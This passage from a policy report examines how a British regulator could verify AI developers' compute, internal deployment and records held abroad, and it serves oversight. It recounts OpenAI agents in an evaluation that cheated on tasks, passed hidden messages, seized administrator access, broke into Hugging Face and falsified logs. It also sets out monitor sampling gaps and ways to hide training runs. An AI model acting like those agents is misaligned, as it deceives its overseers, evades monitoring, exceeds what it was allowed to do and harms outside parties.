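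The method in Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) provides less certainty but causes much less delay. Their software makes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, adds it to a signed record, and replays 1% of steps during training. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it detected nearly all changes to the data that were large enough to plant harmful behaviour. In the main test, training took at most 19% longer. But the software runs on the developer's machines and relies on a protected program that the developer must not be able to alter or imitate, so an inspector would want a stronger check on a developer determined to cheat.

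Cryptographic proofs do not depend on trusting the developer's machine, but they are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million weights. The invented model has 30,000 times as many. If the time grew in proportion, each update would take about eight hours.

For the invented run, checking a sample would be practical. Suppose the run had a million steps of 17 million tokens each. By the sampling formula given earlier, checking 300 random steps would give a 95% chance of catching a company that had falsified 1% of the steps. Repeating those 300 steps would occupy the company's 20,000 chips for about 19 minutes, assuming the company had saved the exact state of the model before each of them. If it saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps, as Donaghy and colleagues did, the inspector would have to repeat whole blocks of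 100, and 300 blocks would take around 32 hours. A rule on how often to save checkpoints would therefore largely determine how much chip time an inspection needs.

### Accounting for the rest of a declared data centre

Repeating steps of the declared run can show that it took place, which sets a minimum for the company's compute. To set a maximum, the inspector must count the chips. In the invented case, the minimum is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 20,000 chips at full speed could do about 10²⁶. Real clusters run below full speed, so the practical maximum is perhaps half that, which is still enough to have trained another model.

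The problem grows when an inspector looks at the whole company. If it has 100,000 chips, a run on 20,000 of them for 60 days uses only about 3% of the year's chip-hours. The other 97% went on experiments, failed runs, inference, idle time and perhaps work the company wants to conceal.

An inspector's count of chips also has to stay accurate after she leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests cameras inside data centres and joint monitoring of everything that goes in or out, as under the START nuclear arms treaty. It rates monitoring entrances as highly feasible and possible within two years.

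Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every external link and compute a hash of all the traffic without revealing its contents to the inspector. The inspector could later pick hashes at random, and the company would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work explained the data. Checking 3,200 records would give a 96% chance of catching a company that had misreported one in a thousand.

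Nobody has built the device. It would make it difficult to get the results of secret training out of the building, though it would not prevent the training itself. The 300-billion-weight model fills 600 gigabytes, which is hard to hide in traffic that an inspector can check. Someone could still carry the model out on a portable drive, so the site would also need guards and searches.

Inspectors could also monitor the links between servers inside the building, which would give them a better view of training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this as feasible but challenging, because those links carry around 100 gigabytes a second. It describes tapping the connections between individual chips as very difficult, because they carry terabytes a second.

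### The legal power that each method needs

The regulator can make many of these checks without a visit. It can obtain logs, invoices and transcripts with an information notice, and can send notices to the electricity supplier and chip seller if it has the power to demand evidence from third parties. It needs a right of entry to count chips or attach a sensor. To repeat training steps, it needs either a copy of the checkpoints or a power to order tests.

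| Method | Legal power | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two compute estimates | Information notice | Simple arithmetic |
| Compare chips with purchase records | Entry to count them, and a notice to the seller | Ordinary audit work |
| Read the chips' built-in sensors | Notice, if the regulator trusts the company's software | Nine types of chip |
| Look for training in a site's power supply | Entry, and a right to leave a meter in place | Simulation only |
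| Clamp a sensor to a chip's power cables | Entry, and a right to leave the sensor in place | One H200 chip |
| Repeat sampled training steps | A sample of checkpoints and data, or an order to run a test | Models of up to about 2 billion weights |
| Record a data centre's traffic | Entry, and a duty on the company to install the device | Design only |

A right to leave equipment in place would be unusual. HSE's powers to bring equipment and take measurements are designed for visits of limited length, whereas power monitoring would have to continue for as long as the company had chips that it could misuse. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would need to monitor their sensor continuously on site. A British statute would have to provide for this expressly and set rules on who pays, who maintains the equipment, and what happens if it interrupts the company's work.

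The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. Inspectors would verify chip use continuously at declared sites, and operators would have to switch off chips if the available methods could not rule out forbidden training. It cites as a precedent American slaughterhouses, which may operate only when government inspectors are present. Such an arrangement is closer to a licence than to an inspection power, and would be hard to justify under a law that only required accurate reporting.

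A law could copy the CMA's power to order a test, so that an inspector could require a company to repeat some of its training steps. She could choose the steps on arrival and watch the company run them on its own chips, so that neither the weights nor the training data left the building. She would need some assurance that the machines were really doing the calculation, which she could get, for example, by repeating a few of the steps on hardware that the regulator had brought.

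### Undeclared computers and rented capacity

Every method so far works only on computers that the inspector knows about. Cankaya and colleagues expressly exclude undeclared computers from their design. In 2023 Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a large stock in secret. But sellers had already shipped hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his plan required, and governments might not be able to find them all. The system would miss training runs small enough to fit on untracked chips.

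An undeclared data centre large enough for a frontier model is hard to hide. The 20,000 chips in the example need 28 megawatts, and the local electricity network operator would know about a connection of that size. The chip seller would have invoices, and builders and neighbours would notice the cooling plant. With evidence like this, a regulator could use a power to enter premises on suspicion, like the one that covers unauthorised atomic work.

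Rented capacity is harder to check because the developer does not need its own building. It can rent chips from a cloud company for two months and have nothing on its own premises except an invoice and some log-in records. The chips may sit among hundreds of thousands that serve other customers. An inspector could count every chip the developer owns and find them all doing declared work, but still learn nothing about the ones it rents.

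The cloud company does have allocation logs and billing records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes an audit for American export controls in which providers would use these records to add up each customer's compute and report it twice a year. A British regulator could use the same records to check a developer's list of training runs. A bill for 28.8 million chip-hours, for example, would match 20,000 chips running for 60 days. If the developer had not declared that run, the regulator could ask about it.

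Bills are more reliable evidence of chip-hours than of FLOP, because the customer pays for a chip whether it is in use or idle, and the provider may not know how heavily it was used. A duty to report rented chip-hours as well as estimated compute would give inspectors a figure to compare directly with the provider's records.

A developer that wanted to hide a run could divide it among several providers, or rent through a subsidiary or a friendly company. If it used four providers, each might see only an ordinary customer renting 5,000 chips. Researchers call this tactic compute structuring, and Rahman and Tajdari say that catching it depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training is harder to recognise when it is spread across providers, and lists checks on customers' identities among the possible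 remedies.

To reconstruct a training run split across providers, a regulator would need records from all the main providers, including who ultimately controlled each customer. An information notice to the developer would not be enough, since a company that hid the run would also hide the invoices. Notices to the providers could work if the law allowed the regulator to send them without first suspecting the developer, and if its powers covered those providers. Some of the largest computers that a British team can rent are abroad, where those powers might not apply. Within Britain, the simplest rule might be to make providers report any customer, or group of connected customers, whose chip-hours passed a set level. The regulator could then compare those reports with the developers' lists before deciding whom to visit.

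## Checking claims about internal deployment

Invoices and repeated training steps could show an inspector that a company trained Model A, but not what its staff did with the model afterwards. The company in the running example also claims that staff use Model A only with monitoring on and limited permissions. To check this claim, the inspector needs records of who used the model, what it could access and what went wrong.

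### Where internal deployment begins

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Taken literally, this definition excludes a model that the company also sells, even if its staff run it with fewer safeguards and let it edit the company's code. An inspection law should cover this internal use too.

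*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes deployment from development, when a system is not yet doing any work for the company. The number of users matters less than what they connect the model to. Suppose ten researchers try out a checkpoint halfway through training. If they only measure its scores, that is development, but if one of them has it repair the software for the next training run and keeps the repair, the checkpoint is doing work for the company.

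Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Such a model is plainly in use, but it is hard to say when that use began, because staff may come to rely on a model gradually. A law that required a report before internal deployment would need to define the start of deployment as a specific event, such as the first time the model gets permission to change the company's code.

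Agents running inside an evaluation are harder to classify, since the company can say that it is testing the model and nobody is using it. But OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law that exempted testing would not have covered the year's best-known incident. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools. Connection to tools would also be a workable legal boundary, which would include the coding model and the agents under test but exclude a checkpoint that only answers exam questions.

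### The claim in five parts

A claim that a model is used internally "only with monitoring on and with limited permissions" is too vague to check. An inspector could break it into five questions and answer each from its own record.

| Question | Main record | How the record can be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access? | Access list and sign-in log | People share accounts, and agents may not appear on the list |
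| Since when? | First entries in the log of the model's use | Staff used an earlier checkpoint under another name |
| With what tools and credentials? | Permission settings and a list of the keys issued | The settings show what the company meant the model to reach |
| Under what monitoring? | The monitor's settings and alerts | The monitor checks only a sample, or misses some routes |
| With what incidents? | Incident tickets and staff messages | Nobody opened a ticket, or someone closed it too soon |

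A company's safety logs can have gaps even if nobody intends to deceive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that switched off the filters against biological weapons and some of the logging for everyone who used the company's platforms for rating its models. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had that access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Some record evidently survived, since Anthropic could count the exchanges, but during those months the company could have honestly given an inspector every safety log it had and still left a large gap.

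Monitoring is usually a matter of degree. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's latest risk report, reproduces the coverage figures. One monitor read all the written reasoning from common agent software. Another, which also received the instructions, checked 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. After software had filtered out false alarms, staff reviewed about 50 cases a week by hand.

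If the monitor checks 0.2% of requests at random, then by the sampling formula given earlier, an agent that makes 100 requests has about an 18% chance of being checked at least once, and one that makes 1,000 has about an 86% chance. Even then, the checked request may be harmless. The inspector should therefore ask what share of Model A's traffic the company monitors and how a request could avoid the monitor. Anthropic acknowledged that staff had simple ways to disable its monitoring, but described them only in the unredacted report.

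### Why outsiders see so little

When a company releases a model, customers, researchers and rivals soon find its faults, but nobody outside can do this for a model used only within the company. Stix and colleagues argue that such a model may also be more dangerous, because staff may use it before anyone has tested it thoroughly or added the safeguards that customers get. The company may let it read confidential code, write new code and run it. In the worst case, the model could alter the systems meant to oversee it.

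They also expected companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer. A developer may gain more from using a model that can do AI research than from selling it, and releasing it helps competitors. They had few examples in 2025. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and had held back a voice-copying system for over a year. They acknowledged that much of their analysis was speculative because companies disclosed so little.

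Anthropic's August report provides better evidence. It described two unreleased models, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company called one of them "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and intended to use it only internally. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff already used that model heavily. The prediction has therefore come true for at least one leading developer, though outsiders know this only because the developer told them.

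Kwon and Casper also point out that a regulator can usually demand documents only from a company that the law covers, but whether the law covers a company may depend on facts about its internal models that the regulator does not have. Their example is a proposed American federal law that would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. New York's RAISE Act makes large developers register, which identifies the companies but not the models they use internally.

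HSE mostly avoids this problem because the 1974 Act places duties on every employer, so an inspector may visit a factory without first knowing what is inside. An AI law could do the same by covering every developer above a certain size, measured by something officials can see from outside, such as revenue or the number of chips the developer rents.

### What developers have to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has some of the most explicit rules on internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about three times the compute of the largest hypothetical training run in the previous section. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets round oversight. They must also send the state's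 Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

SB 53 requires the company's framework to cover how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", but does not define that term. Giving ten researchers access to a checkpoint probably does not count as extensive use, but using a model to write most of the company's code surely does. The company has to judge many of the cases in between.

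SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An inspector could use a duty like this, because a lie about monitoring might breach it, but California has no inspector. Officials receive summaries without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for verifying them. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request, and companies may have trade secrets removed even from the copies that go to legislators, according to CalMatters (2025).

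Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue developing it, sell it "and/or use the model", according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says they must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. But the detailed report on a model is due only before the developer puts it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a model that never leaves the company, officials mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures. The company also judges for itself whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

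Developers' own risk reports can contain more than either regime requires. Anthropic's reports list the kinds of monitoring it uses and include its failures. In the August edition, the company disclosed that it had run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and raised its estimate of the risk posed by its models acting against its wishes from "very low" to "low". A company deserves some credit for volunteering bad news, but readers still cannot tell what it has overlooked.

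Anthropic removes passages that might help people misuse its models or reveal commercial secrets. Its technical staff and some outside reviewers may read the full text and object to the cuts. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. Anthropic chose what to share, but an inspector could ask for the rest of the monitoring results and the staff's answers.

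### How OpenAI missed the July 2026 incident

To measure how well its models could break into software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages in an internal store of software packages, and they reached the internet from there. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

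OpenAI published its own account on 26 August. Agents had begun leaving messages in the store in May, and on 26 June some gained administrator control of it. A security alert the next day led staff to the evaluation, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store crashed, staff discovered the break-in, took the store offline and preserved its contents. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how much the agents' messages mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board.

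OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI did not know this at the time. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

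In early July, OpenAI could honestly have offered the reassurance that only a small number of staff used this model, that its test environment had no direct connection to the internet, and that the company monitored its models' reasoning. But a list of the staff with access would not have shown the agents they had launched, and the network settings did not show the indirect route to the internet. The monitoring had focused more on models that wrote code for staff than on research workloads like this one.

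The incident tickets were the most revealing record. An inspector who visited on 6 July and asked for recent security tickets would have learned that OpenAI's own agents had taken over an internal system. Visiting and asking at the right time would have required either luck or a duty on the developer to report such events. British inspectors could not have relied on the AI agent clause, because it might not cover a break-in confined to the developer's own computers.

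SB 53 might not have required a report either. Most of its categories of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the July incident meets these conditions.

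### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They could request more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

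They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. A search found between three and six agents that had thought of warning a human, but none of them warned anyone.

The investigators nearly had to rely on much less complete evidence. By the end of their first visit, OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to its writer. They could trace only three of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, in mid-August, it supplied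 almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in this set and concluded that it covered just over 90% of the activity.

An inspector could copy this method. For example, she could check whether a company has produced every log of Model A's use by picking code changes that the model made and looking in the logs for the session that produced each one.

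An inspector with HSE's powers could have demanded the larger set of transcripts on the first day. That might have saved about two weeks, though OpenAI said that assembling the full data would take time, and a legal demand would not have sped up the computing. The powers would have added much more on the subjects that OpenAI had excluded from the investigation: the messages from May, the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its response to the incident. The public has only OpenAI's account of all of these. An inspector would also have chosen which dates to examine, and could have required the staff on call on 27 June to explain why they let the test continue.

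She could also have looked into an apparent contradiction between the two reports. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so the record showed one command while the agent ran another. These were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. OpenAI may have meant different attempts or different logs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

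Legal powers would not have solved every problem the investigators faced. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A regulator could use another company's model, but its staff would still have too much to read themselves. The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. An inspector with the power to order tests might have had it switched on again, but would have needed a very secure place to run it.

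OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important, and they said it had not, except where noted. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but stood by their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of American air-crash investigators, imposed by law if companies would not offer it.

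An inspector would not need to worry about being invited back, but the public might learn less from an inspection, because inspectors must generally keep trade secrets confidential and may have to protect a prosecution. METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack ended, whereas the ICO took two and a half years to publish its final account of Cambridge Analytica. But METR's inquiry was much narrower than the one it had recommended in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and could take weeks or months.

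### Preserving the evidence

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. This was sensible, but it changed the evidence. METR studied a copy of the message board from the same day. By then, agents had spent about a day with powers that would probably have let them edit the board. Earlier resets of the agents' environments had erased an estimated 3% to 4% of their activity.

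Ordinary deletion can do as much damage. Suppose a company keeps its logs for 30 days. A regulator's order on 21 July, when OpenAI made the incident public, would have preserved logs back to 21 June, including those covering the takeover of the package store on 26 June. If nobody had asked until 29 July, when METR and OpenAI agreed on their terms, the oldest log would have dated from 29 June, and investigators would have had no logs of the takeover or the alert that followed it.

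A company's current access list shows only who can use a model today. If the company removed 40 people last week, only the history of changes would show that they had ever had access. An inspector with a right of entry but no right to see that history may not discover the earlier access.

In the first few days, a preservation order could therefore matter more than entry. Some British inspectors can already make one. A regulator can email the order within an hour of hearing about an incident, before it has found an engineer to send or decided whether it needs a warrant. The order should cover the history of access, permissions and monitoring, as well as the logs, tickets and relevant checkpoints. It should also let the company contain the danger, for example by copying a compromised server before wiping it. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the main model behind the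 attack, and of related internal models, into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This kept the evidence and made the models harder to misuse.

An order to preserve records protects only those that still exist when it arrives, and the regulator can issue one only if it knows that something has happened. A company that notices its agents misbehaving and tells nobody will go on deleting its logs on schedule. To prevent this, a law would have to set minimum periods for keeping records. Full transcripts take up a lot of space and may contain personal data, so a few months might be reasonable for them. Records of who had access to a model, what the model could access and when its monitoring was off take up far less space, and a company could keep them for years.

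## Offices in Britain, computers and records abroad

A regulator could email a preservation order to a developer's London office within an hour of an incident, but the logs might be on computers in Texas. Several leading developers employ researchers in Britain, while most of the world's largest AI data centres are in the United States. An inspector therefore needs to know whether she may enter a building in Britain, whether, once inside, she may read records the company stores abroad, and whether her regulator may order a foreign company to send them.

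### What there is to inspect in Britain

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London and employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI had around 200 London staff in April 2026, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports that its new King's Cross office will have room for 544. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised on the lease, lists research, engineering, sales, policy and customer support teams there. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reports that the London team was contributing to GPT-5.2 and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

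Most of the computers that AI developers use are outside Britain. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks 99 large AI data centres using satellite images and building permits. At the end of November 2026 the three largest were SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 megawatts), an Amazon site at New Carlisle (1,037 megawatts) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 megawatts). According to Epoch AI, Anthropic uses both New Carlisle and Colossus 2. The power figures are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about four in five of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site can run many jobs at once, so Anthropic's use of New Carlisle does not show which models it trained there.

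The five largest American sites have about 4.4 gigawatts between them. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that Great Britain has connected only about 2 gigawatts of data centres of every kind, and that about 73 gigawatts more are waiting for a grid connection. Many of these projects may never open. Britain approved nearly £10 billion of data centres in 2025, but developers built less than £1 billion's worth, according to Electric Insights' *Britain’s AI ambitions depend on the grid*.

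Two of the best-known UK AI projects are in trouble. The British company Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips at Loughton in Essex in early 2027 (RCR Wireless, *Nscale outlines major UK AI infra commitment with partners*). *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft, the site's only publicly announced customer, has since withdrawn, and that Nscale has heard there will not be enough power until the 2030s. OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project in April 2026 because of energy costs and regulation. It had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

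Larger sites are planned. In March 2026 a campus of up to 1,000 megawatts at Elsham in Lincolnshire won approval, and in November the power company Drax announced a £20 billion AI data centre at Britain's largest power station, according to Stan (2026), in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station*. For now, one of the country's largest working AI computers is Isambard-AI, a public research machine in Bristol with about 5,400 chips. The invented training run described earlier, which used 20,000 chips for 60 days, would take more than seven months on a machine of that size, but could take less than two months at Loughton, if it ever opens as planned.

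### Entering here and reading from here

An officer with the power to enter a company's British premises can use it whether the company is British or foreign, but cannot use it to enter premises abroad. The CMA's own barrister told the Court of Appeal in 2023 that a raid on premises abroad was "out of the question".

Foreign records are easier to reach from an office in Britain. CMA officers with a warrant can require electronic information that is accessible from the premises, and Financier Worldwide's *CMA’s increased powers in UK competition law investigations* (2024) notes that this could include information stored outside the UK. In practice, officers can reach only what the staff in the building can open. If a company gives its London researchers access to all its training logs, a British search can reach those logs, unlike logs kept on a system that only American staff can use. The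 company may have good security reasons for restricting access, so an inspector could not treat the restriction as a sign of guilt.

### The American company that could ignore a notice

If the records are not accessible from Britain, the regulator has to ask for them. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates large and complex frauds, found that a regulator's power to compel a foreign company to answer depends on the wording and purpose of the statute.

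In 2017 the SFO was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, Inc, an American company that had never itself carried on business in the UK. The subsidiary handed over some documents and said that its parent held any others. When officers of the parent came to London for a meeting that July, the SFO handed one of them a notice demanding the parent's documents. Failing to comply with such a notice is a crime.

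The High Court upheld the demand because it thought KBR, Inc had a "sufficient connection" with the UK. The UK Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). The court started from a presumption that Parliament does not generally mean its laws to apply abroad, partly out of respect for other states. When Parliament does mean a law to apply abroad, it often says so expressly, and the SFO's statute contained no such words.

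The SFO argued that serious fraud is often international, so its power would fail if it did not extend overseas. The judges replied that Parliament had provided another way to get foreign evidence. Under mutual legal assistance, one state asks another to collect evidence, and rules govern how the requesting state may use it and when it must return it. They thought Parliament was unlikely to have wanted the SFO to bypass those safeguards by handing a notice to a visitor. They also refused to read a "sufficient connection" test into the statute, because that would have meant rewriting it.

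The decision protects foreign companies but not British companies that use foreign servers. Morrison & Foerster (2021), a law firm, expected the SFO to go on compelling British companies to produce documents they kept on a server or in an office overseas.

### The German carmakers that could not

The CMA met the same problem in March 2022, when it opened an investigation into a suspected cartel over the recycling of old cars. Its notices to the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen also demanded documents from the German parents. BMW's subsidiary answered that it could not obtain its parent's documents. The parent refused to supply them, and the CMA fined it £30,000 plus £15,000 a day, the most the law then allowed.

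In February 2023 a joint judgment of the High Court and the Competition Appeal Tribunal called the CMA's reading of its powers "aggressively extraterritorial" and ruled for the carmakers. The Court of Appeal's *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG* (2024) reversed it, for reasons that fit together as follows:

1. The ban on cartels covers agreements made abroad if the parties carry them out, or intend to, in the UK.
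2. The CMA's power to open an investigation extends just as far.
3. The power to demand documents exists to serve those investigations, so Parliament must have meant it to have the same reach.
4. Otherwise, conspirators could escape by meeting and keeping their papers abroad.

The judges distinguished KBR's case partly because Parliament had not created an equivalent system of mutual assistance for competition cases.

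They also decided that a British subsidiary that receives a notice must hand over what the notice requires from its whole corporate group, even if it has no legal control over its parent, because competition law applies to an "undertaking", which can be a whole group. This is much stronger than the ordinary rule that a company must produce documents it controls itself, even if they are overseas. Travers Smith, another law firm, points out that nobody disputed that the subsidiaries had to do that.

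Both carmakers appealed to the Supreme Court but withdrew in June 2025, so that court never ruled on the point. The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* records that BMW's fine for ignoring the notice fell to zero in a settlement. By then the dispute over the notice had lasted more than three years, and the CMA had settled the cartel case for more than £77 million in fines.

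A new AI regulator might not win the same argument. The Court of Appeal relied on a ban that already applied abroad and on a special meaning of "undertaking" that health and safety law does not share. If an AI law allowed demands to "any person" without further detail, the courts would have to decide whether it was more like the SFO's statute or the CMA's.

### The connection tests in the 2024 Act

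Parliament removed most of the doubt for the CMA while the carmakers' appeals were pending. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* added section 44B to the Competition Act 1998. In a cartel case, the CMA may now send an information notice to someone outside the UK, and may demand documents held outside it, if the CMA is investigating that person's activities or the person has a "UK connection". A person has one if they meet any of these descriptions:

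- a United Kingdom national
- an individual who is habitually resident in the UK
- a body incorporated under the law of any part of the UK
- a person, including a company, that carries on business in the UK.

The connection test therefore applies to foreign witnesses but not to suspects. A routine check on an AI developer would involve no suspect, so the regulator could send notices abroad only to anyone who meets the test. The 2024 Act also has a precedent for this. When the CMA studies how well a market works, it can send notices abroad to anyone who meets one of the four descriptions, without having to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

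The digital markets rules rely less on the connection test. Under section 111, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Extra-territorial application* (2024), the CMA can send a notice abroad to any company that is part of a designated undertaking. A law that designated frontier developers by group could give a regulator the same power, which would prevent arguments about which company in the group does business in Britain.

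The CMA can email a notice to a foreign company or leave it at a place in the UK where the company carries on business, so it no longer has to wait for an executive to visit.

### Why a valid order may achieve nothing

A British regulator can fine a foreign company that ignores a valid notice, but it may be unable to collect the fine. It can pursue the company's money and property in Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority would need a court's permission to pursue assets abroad, and courts in most countries are reluctant to collect another state's penalties. The European Commission has had the same difficulty. By 2018 it had never enforced a procedural fine against a company outside the European Economic Area, and it frequently sent its demands to a subsidiary inside the area instead.

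Whether a developer complies depends less on the size of the maximum fine than on what it has in Britain. A company with British customers, staff and a long lease has reasons to comply, while a company that only publishes its model weights online has almost no reason to.

Foreign law may also forbid what a British notice requires. BMW told the CMA that even voluntary compliance risked breaching German and EU data protection law. The CMA can fine a company only if it has no "reasonable excuse" for refusing, and a real conflict of laws might well be a reasonable excuse. Britain has a similar law of its own, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which lets ministers forbid people in the UK to give documents to a foreign authority. The Act was a response to what ministers saw as American overreach in competition cases.

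For AI, the most likely conflict is with American law, which generally stops communications companies from giving the contents of customers' messages to foreign governments. An agreement with Britain lifts that restriction for investigations of serious crime, but a compute inspection would not be one. If the restriction covers conversations with a chatbot, which is arguable, a developer could withhold those transcripts. It would have a much weaker case for withholding logs of its own staff using Model A. The US government could also create a direct conflict by ordering developers not to cooperate. In September 2026 the White House only asked them to keep new models from AISI, but a legally binding order would force them to disobey one of the two governments.

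### A London laboratory that trains abroad

Suppose the company that declared 816,000 chip-hours for Model A has its headquarters in London and ran the missing stage, Heron, on 8,000 rented chips in another country. An inspector with the right powers could do most of her work without leaving London. She could enter the office, question the engineer, have him open the scheduler's table, and demand the supplier's invoices. Because the company is British, it would have to produce its own documents wherever it kept them.

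An inspector at the British office could not count the overseas chips or attach a sensor to them. She could order the laboratory to repeat some training steps and watch on a screen, but she would have to trust that the overseas machines were running those steps.

She would also want the supplier's copies of the invoices. Large cloud companies usually do business in Britain, so a notice modelled on section 44B could require such a company to send them. If the chips belonged to the laboratory's foreign parent, the regulator would need a rule like the one for undertakings.

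A law could also require the laboratory to secure access for inspectors by contract. British financial firms that outsource important work already have to ensure that regulators have access to the relevant data and the supplier's premises. An AI law could forbid a laboratory from renting chips for a large training run from any supplier that refused similar terms. The inspector would then enter a foreign data centre with the owner's consent, if the foreign government did not object.

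The reporting duty would have to apply to the developer wherever it trained its models. If the duty covered only training in Britain, the laboratory could lawfully leave Heron off the form.

### An American developer with a London office

An inspector would have less to inspect in Britain if an American developer had research and sales staff in London. The inspector could enter the office and question the people in it. A researcher who helped train Model A might be able to open its logs, but a salesperson might have access only to customer accounts.

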